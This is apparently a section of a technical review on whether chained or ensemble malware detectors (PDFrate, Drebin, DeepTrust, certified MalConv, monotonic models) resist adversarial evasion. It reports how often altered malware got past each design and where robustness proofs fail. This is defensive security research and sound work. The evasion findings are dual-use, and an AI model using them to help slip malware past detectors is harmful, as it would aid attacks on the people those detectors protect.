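*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) suggests what such an attacker could do. Its attackers saw only whether PDFrate accepted a document, but they could keep altering it and trying again. They ran the altered documents in isolation to check that the malware still worked. All 500 malicious documents got past the usual 50% threshold. The researchers then lowered the threshold, which has the same effect on an attacker as blocking uncertain documents. With at most 2,500 queries per document, 68% got through at a 40% threshold and 35% at a 35% threshold.

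A threshold of 35% is the lower edge of the uncertain range when the defender requires 30% agreement. At that threshold, Smutz and Stavrou's ready-made attack succeeded 12% of the time, about a third as often as the attackers who could keep trying. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways. The 2017 study did not include a threshold of 25%, the lower edge of the usual range. That threshold would presumably have stopped more of the documents, at least within 2,500 queries.

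### New malware and confident mistakes

Smutz and Stavrou also rebuilt Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, as a random forest. It returned an "uncertain" verdict more often than PDFrate did, for 4.5% of benign apps and 14.9% of malicious ones. An app store that received 10,000 benign apps a day would have to review about 450 of them.

The forest was good at flagging unfamiliar malware. When Smutz and Stavrou left one malware family at a time out of the training data, the forest labeled an average of 75.2% of the omitted family uncertain and 8.2% malicious. The original Drebin, a single linear model, detected 50.6%. This comparison favors the forest, because counting uncertain apps as caught means blocking 4.9% of benign apps, compared with about 1% for the original. The forest still labeled most apps from two of the 20 families benign.

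Later work supports the method for unfamiliar malware but not for malware altered to evade detection. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, combined four designs of Android detector with six ways of estimating confidence, including groups of ten networks. The estimates helped when apps came from a different source than the training data. But when the researchers altered 1,100 malicious apps to fool a stand-in network, two of the four designs detected none of them with any of the six ways of estimating confidence.

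These detectors were also almost completely confident in their wrong answers. All ten networks in a group must have agreed that the malware was benign, so an "uncertain" verdict would have caught nothing. The networks in each group used the same features and differed mainly in their random starting values. The other two designs used different features from the stand-in, and their groups still detected 91% and 81% of the altered apps.

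Smutz and Stavrou had already found signs that features matter most. They built groups of 100 support vector machines, models that each use a single boundary to separate malicious files from benign ones. Two attacks that reliably fooled one such model had very different results against the groups.

| How the group's members differed | First attack, stopped out of 100 | Second attack, stopped out of 100 |
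|---|---|---|
| Each used a random 10% of the features | 99 | 92 |
| Each used a random 12.5% of the features | 5 | 1 |
| Each used a random half of the training files | 0 | 0 |

"Stopped" here includes documents judged uncertain. Varying the training files did nothing. Varying the features worked almost perfectly at the right setting, but a small change in that setting removed nearly all the protection, even against an attacker who had prepared for a single model rather than the group. A defender could easily choose the wrong setting without noticing, because both settings did equally well on ordinary documents.

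### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust tries to make its detectors differ through training instead of features. Its two neural networks have the same design, and both use Drebin's list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no facts about an app. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained the first network intensively on altered apps. They also replaced its "malicious" and "benign" training labels with values halfway between the true label and another model's estimate. They trained the second less intensively on altered apps and used ordinary labels. The first network is harder to fool, while the second raises fewer false alarms.

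An app goes through up to three steps:

1. The strongly hardened network gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.78 means that the app is malicious, and the process ends.
2. Otherwise, the mildly hardened network scores the app, and 0.5 or more means malicious. If the score is lower, a further check trained on benign apps decides whether to accept the benign verdict.
3. If the check doesn't accept it, the strongly hardened network's score decides after all, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

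Only one network's score determines the verdict on any given app, but either network can block an app by itself. If the strongly hardened network gives an app 0.90, DeepTrust blocks it without using the other network's score. If the strongly hardened network gives 0.20 and the mildly hardened one gives 0.60, the mildly hardened network's score is enough to block the app. DeepTrust therefore follows the any-alarm rule, except that it can overrule a weak alarm (a score between 0.5 and 0.78) from the strongly hardened network.

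The exception made the system eligible for the contest, which was held at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning and capped the false positive rate at 1%. The table shows the results on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps, all newer than the training data. SecSVM, a linear model built to resist evasion, was the next-best entry.

| Detector | False positive rate | Malware detected, unaltered | After up to 25 changes | After up to 50 | After up to 100 |
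|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly hardened network | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Mildly hardened network | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |

A plain any-alarm chain of the two networks, with both thresholds at 0.5, would have flagged at least 1.70% of benign apps and failed to qualify. Letting the mildly hardened network overrule weak alarms reduced this to 0.98%. In return, DeepTrust caught slightly less unaltered malware, and less of the lightly altered malware, than the strongly hardened network alone, though it did better against heavier alteration. It caught 19.9% of heavily altered apps, which is 266% higher than SecSVM's result (the figure in the paper's abstract), but about four out of five still got through.

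### What the attackers didn't know

The contest's attacker knew the features but not the networks inside DeepTrust, and could submit as many queries as needed, seeing DeepTrust's score each time. The attacks changed lists of features, so some of the altered apps might not have worked.

Hiding the networks probably accounts for much of DeepTrust's robustness. Suppose an app scores 0.80 on the strongly hardened network and an alteration lowers this to 0.77. The final score now comes from the mildly hardened network, which might give the app 0.95. An attacker who sees only the final score would think the alteration had made things worse and might discard it, even though it was progress. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this confusion and describe the system as unpredictable for an attacker. But an attacker with copies of both networks could watch the two scores separately. Nobody has published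 a test of DeepTrust against such an attacker. *MultiEvasion* had a 99.5% success rate against two known detectors, which is a reason to expect DeepTrust to do much worse in such a test.

DeepTrust detected 77.7% of altered malware in a more realistic test, where the attacker altered working apps and knew neither the model nor its features. That was almost as much as it detected before alteration, and the next-best detector caught 35.8%. DeepTrust was not an official entry in that part of the contest. The attack was effective against other detectors, cutting the original Drebin's detection rate from 77.3% to 3.8%.

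### Whether training for difference helped

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues credit DeepTrust's results to how differently its networks represent apps. To measure this, they trained four networks in unusual ways and compared each with an ordinary one. They mapped how each network grouped the apps internally and calculated the correlation between its raw scores and those of the ordinary network, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly.

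They then paired each network with the ordinary one in a simpler sequence without the extra check. Nothing in this version can overrule an alarm, so an app counts as malicious if either network scores it at 0.5 or more. This directly tests the any-alarm rule, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. The table shows the detection rates after up to 25 changes.

| Training of the unusual network | Correlation with the ordinary network | Alone | Paired, any-alarm | Paired, scores averaged |
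|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly softened labels | 0.97 | 20.6% | 23.4% | 15.8% |
| More strongly softened labels | 0.93 | 16.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Altered apps, up to 100 changes | 0.87 | 37.7% | 40.1% | 21.7% |
| Altered apps, up to 75 changes | 0.82 | 31.4% | 37.1% | 21.3% |

Two of the any-alarm results are almost certainly swapped in the paper. As published, adding the ordinary network to the one trained on up to 100 changes reduced false alarms from 78 to 60, which is impossible because adding a detector under this rule never removes an alarm. The table above swaps the two rows back, which makes all the figures for unaltered apps consistent.

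The correction weakens the paper's main argument. In the published order, the pair with the lowest correlation gains the most from being combined, almost nine percentage points. In the corrected order, the four pairs gain about three, six, two and six points, with no clear link to the correlation, though four pairs are too few to rule one out. The paper acknowledges that the differences emerged from the training methods and that nobody optimised them directly. It gives no correlation for the two networks in the winning system.

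Averaging the scores did worse than using the unusual network alone in every case, because the ordinary network's low scores pulled down the average for files the unusual network flagged. Li and Li's groups of Android detectors may have had the same problem. The any-alarm pairs did better than the averaged ones but raised more false alarms, 1.2% against 0.5% for the pair with the lowest correlation, so part of their advantage comes from flagging files more readily.

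### When one detector wrongly flags a benign file

The any-alarm rule would work especially badly with a large group of weak members, such as PDFrate's trees. With the university's training set, 46.4% of benign documents got at least one "malicious" vote, and the rule would have blocked all of them.

With mutual agreement analysis, one tree's mistake makes no difference. The majority rule would have blocked 150 of the 99,727 benign documents. The "uncertain" verdict reduced that to 55 but sent another 455 for review. A single mistake would matter more in a small chain. If one of three detectors flags a file, 33% of the votes are "malicious", so the file is uncertain and someone has to examine it. Smutz and Stavrou did not test such small groups.

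In DeepTrust, the mildly hardened network can block a benign app alone, and so can the strongly hardened one if its score is at least 0.78. A weaker false alarm from the strongly hardened network can still be overruled without any work for an analyst. But the same rule can let malware through. If the strongly hardened network gives a malicious app 0.77, an attacker only has to get it past the other network and the extra check.

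## Whether proofs of robustness survive chaining

The detection rates in the earlier experiments apply only to the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack could lower any of them. A robustness certificate removes this uncertainty for a limited set of changes by proving that none of them will alter a detector's verdict on a particular file, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Changes outside the set may still succeed. A proof about one detector doesn't automatically hold for a chain that contains it. It holds under the any-alarm rule but can fail badly when the chain lets the most certain detector decide.

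### What a certificate covers

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certified a version of MalConv against small edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single byte. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes 99.5% of the bytes from each at random, runs MalConv on what remains, and counts each result as a vote. Certifying one file takes on the order of a thousand copies.

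The proof works because an edited byte rarely survives the deletion. If an attacker edits r bytes, a copy keeps no trace of the edits with probability 0.995ʳ, so the edits can change at most a share 1 − 0.995ʳ of the votes. If every copy looked malicious before the attack, the majority vote stays malicious for up to 138 edits, or up to 101 if only 90% of the copies did. The detector estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

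Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee but leaves MalConv with less to judge.

| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy | Edits covered, median file |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At the 99.5% setting, the median certificate covers edits to about 0.06% of the file. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, and four of them changed files by far more than that. But in a sample of programs, 83% of signature matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker might escape a signature with a change that the certified model provably withstands.

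The certified models have done poorly against larger changes. In EXE-Bench, where some attacks added megabytes to a file, this certified version of MalConv got a robustness score of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary one. Its speed score implies that it takes about 1.7 seconds per file rather than 0.02. Ponte and colleagues didn't attack the certified models directly, because that would have taken too much computing, so the 0.14 may be too high.

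Other certificates cover different changes to a file. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a detector that cuts a file into chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If 15 of 20 chunks look malicious, an attacker who overwrites any four of them still leaves at least 11 malicious votes, which is still a majority. The method needs no random sampling, so its guarantee is exact. But an attacker who can add enough harmless-looking chunks will change the majority to benign.

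Some certificates cover changes to a file's features rather than to the file itself. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a verdict won't change if the file's list of EMBER features changes only slightly. In its worked example, the certificate covers a distance of up to 0.23 between lists. One of the features is the file's size in bytes, so unless the features are rescaled, adding a single byte exceeds that distance. The formula also assumes random noise on every feature, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features they keep, so the guarantee may not hold even for small distances.

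### Cascades with false certificates

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers that run in a fixed order. Each model labels the picture and tries to certify its label. The cascade uses the label from the first model that succeeds and counts the picture as certified. If none succeeds, it uses the last model's label without a certificate.

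A cascade may not be safe even though every certificate it issues comes from a model that proved its answer. Suppose an attacker may change a picture by up to 1 unit, and we compare two models on an original and a version changed by 0.9.

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dog, not certified | Cat, certified | Cat, certified |
| Changed by 0.9 | Dog, certified | Cat, not certified | Dog, certified |

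Both models' certificates hold. Model B certified "cat" for the original picture and still answers "cat" after the change. Model A certified "dog" for the changed picture and also answers "dog" for the original. The cascade nevertheless switches from "cat", which it had certified, to "dog" within the allowed distance. Model B's proof covers its own answer but not which model's answer the cascade uses.

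Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 cascades that other researchers had built, each with two to seven models. The table shows how often they found a counterexample to a certificate on a correctly labelled picture.

| Pictures | Limit on the change | Cascades | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Per pixel | 5 | 82–89% |
| Handwritten digits | Overall | 3 | 41–52% |
| Small photographs | Per pixel | 4 | 10–18% |
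| Small photographs | Overall | 3 | 3–4% |

In one of the digit cascades, the best single model was provably right on 95.5% of the test pictures. The cascade appeared to raise this to 96.3%, but only 11.2% survived the attack. The paper overstates its results when it describes cascades as almost always less robust than their best member, because the attack pushed only 7 of the 15 cascades below that member's proven level. These figures came from a faster, approximate version of the attack, so a stronger one might lower the other eight as well. On one cascade, the full version cut the surviving share from 7.7% to 4.9%.

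A malware chain with this design would let a file pass as soon as one detector certified it as benign. An attacker could look for a version of the malware that an early detector certifies as benign, and the chain would never use a later detector's proof.

Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting instead and prove that it keeps certificates valid. No allowed change to the input can alter a certified vote, so in the worst case all the uncertified votes go to the strongest rival. The group certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it would still win in that case. With three equal votes, two certified votes for "cat" are enough, whatever the third model does.

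In theory, weighted voting can certify more pictures than any single member. If three models each certify 50 of 100 pictures, and two of them certify each of 75 pictures, an equally weighted vote certifies those 75. In practice, weighted voting never beat the best single model. The existing cascades had trained each later model on the pictures that earlier ones couldn't certify, so the models rarely certified the same pictures. Models trained separately on all the pictures were too similar to add much. In most cases, the best weights gave nearly all of the vote to one model.

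### Why the any-alarm rule keeps the proof

If one detector in a chain provably flags every version of a malicious file that an attacker can make with a given set of changes, the chain also flags them all under the any-alarm rule, because no other detector can withdraw the alarm. This holds even if the attacker knows every detector and fools all the others. In a chain of three, the majority rule would require such a proof for two detectors, and the unanimous-alarm rule would require it for all three.

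If several detectors in the chain have robustness proofs, the chain is safe against any change that at least one of the proofs covers, but not necessarily against combinations of changes. For example, one detector may have a proof against a hundred edited bytes and another against content added at the end of the file, but a file changed in both ways can fall outside both proofs.

A chain also loses the guarantee if it can accept a file before the certified detector examines it, as OBELISK's faster versions could if that detector came last. The same is true if the chain can overrule the detector's alarm, as DeepTrust sometimes can, or if it picks its members at random and leaves the detector out. Crashes are another problem, because SLIFER counted a crashed analysis as benign, and a proof about the detector's verdict wouldn't cover files on which it gives none.

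The chain inherits all of the certified detector's false alarms. Benign verdicts also become harder to certify, since every member would have to certify them. This matters less, because attackers have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious.

### Scores that can only rise

A limit on the size of a change doesn't suit malware well, because attackers can alter a file as much as they like. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) limited the kinds of change instead. It used a monotonic model, the type that later formed one part of PEberus. Of 13 categories of features, it kept 8 in which attackers can easily change a value in one direction only. For example, adding an unneeded library function to a program is easier than removing one that the malware uses.

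The easy changes can never lower the malware score, however many the attacker makes, even if the attacker has the whole model. On files newer than its training data, the detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, about 13% less than an ordinary model with all the features.

The guarantee holds only if the list of changes that attackers can easily make is correct. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers would struggle to get malware digitally signed by a trusted company. Microsoft reports that several malware families have carried trusted signatures, in many cases because attackers impersonated real businesses to obtain them, so its own monotonic models ignore signatures. The mathematics was sound in both cases, but an attacker with a stolen identity could make a change that Incer and colleagues' proof had ruled out.

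### ERDALT and its certified relative

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) extend this idea by proving that any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a preprocessing step followed by a monotonically increasing function. A designer therefore gives up nothing in principle by choosing that form. The proof doesn't show how to find a good preprocessing step, but they try two ways.

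The certified version uses 40 features, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions, which the researchers picked by hand because they judged them hard to reduce without the malware's source code. A monotonic model guarantees that an attacker who can only raise these values or leave them unchanged cannot lower the score. The guarantee doesn't extend to malware authors, who have the source code, or to packing that hides imported functions and so lowers their count.

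ERDALT, the second version, learns its preprocessing from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can swap one Windows function for an equivalent one. If a program calls the first function five times and the second twice, three swaps change the counts to two and five. A detector can't rely on either count alone, but their sum stays at seven. ERDALT learns weighted sums of this kind and passes them to a monotonic network.

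Write L for the preprocessing step and d₁, d₂ and so on for the differences that successive alterations make to the features. Training pushes L(d) to be zero or more for every known alteration. Because L is linear, an altered file has

L(altered) = L(original) + L(d₁) + L(d₂) + … + L(dₙ) ≥ L(original),

so the monotonic network can't give it a lower score. This would be a certificate if the designer knew every difference that an attacker could produce. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 altered examples, so they claim only that ERDALT is robust in tests. The argument also requires an alteration to have one of a limited number of effects on the features, which is at best approximately true for proportions such as EMBER's byte counts.

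They tested each detector with eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files it had recognised. The third column of the table gives the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, where guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of these files that no attack got past the detector.

| Detector | Features | Malware scored above benign | Withstood all attacks |
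|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic trees (certified) | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Monotonic network (certified) | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |

Most of the robustness came from the choice of features. With the 40 features, ordinary trees already withstood 99% of the attacks. Making the trees monotonic raised this to 100% and provided the proof, but lowered the figure in the third column by 16 points. The drop with ERDALT is much smaller, though it wasn't the best uncertified option. A random forest that used only the EMBER features whose values never fell in the example attacks reached 95.2% and withstood every attack.

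The third column doesn't show how many false alarms a chain would inherit. At a 1% false positive rate, a score of 76.2% is compatible with any detection rate from almost zero to about 77%. Without the actual false positive rate, nobody can tell whether the certified trees would be usable in a chain.

### A certified member against an attacker who knows the chain

Incer and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a chain that includes their detector scans a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones. Their detector would flag about 620 of the malicious files, and would keep flagging them after any number of the changes its proof covers, even if the attacker fooled every other detector in the chain. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 16 for each malicious file it flagged.

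The other 380 files have no such protection, and an attacker with a private copy of the chain would start with one of them. The certified detector would also use up the whole 1% that Microsoft's contest allowed for false positives. To leave room for other members' false positives, it would need a stricter threshold, and its guarantee would cover less than 62% of the files.

If the detector does recognise an attacker's malware, the attacker has to find a change that the certificate does not cover. As with any usable chain, such a change probably exists, but finding it may take more skill or the source code. Obfuscation was enough to evade PEberus's monotonic model, and a certified behavioural detector might prevent this. Gimenez and colleagues suggest dynamic analysis for future work and note that an existing certificate for dynamic detectors covers only small changes.
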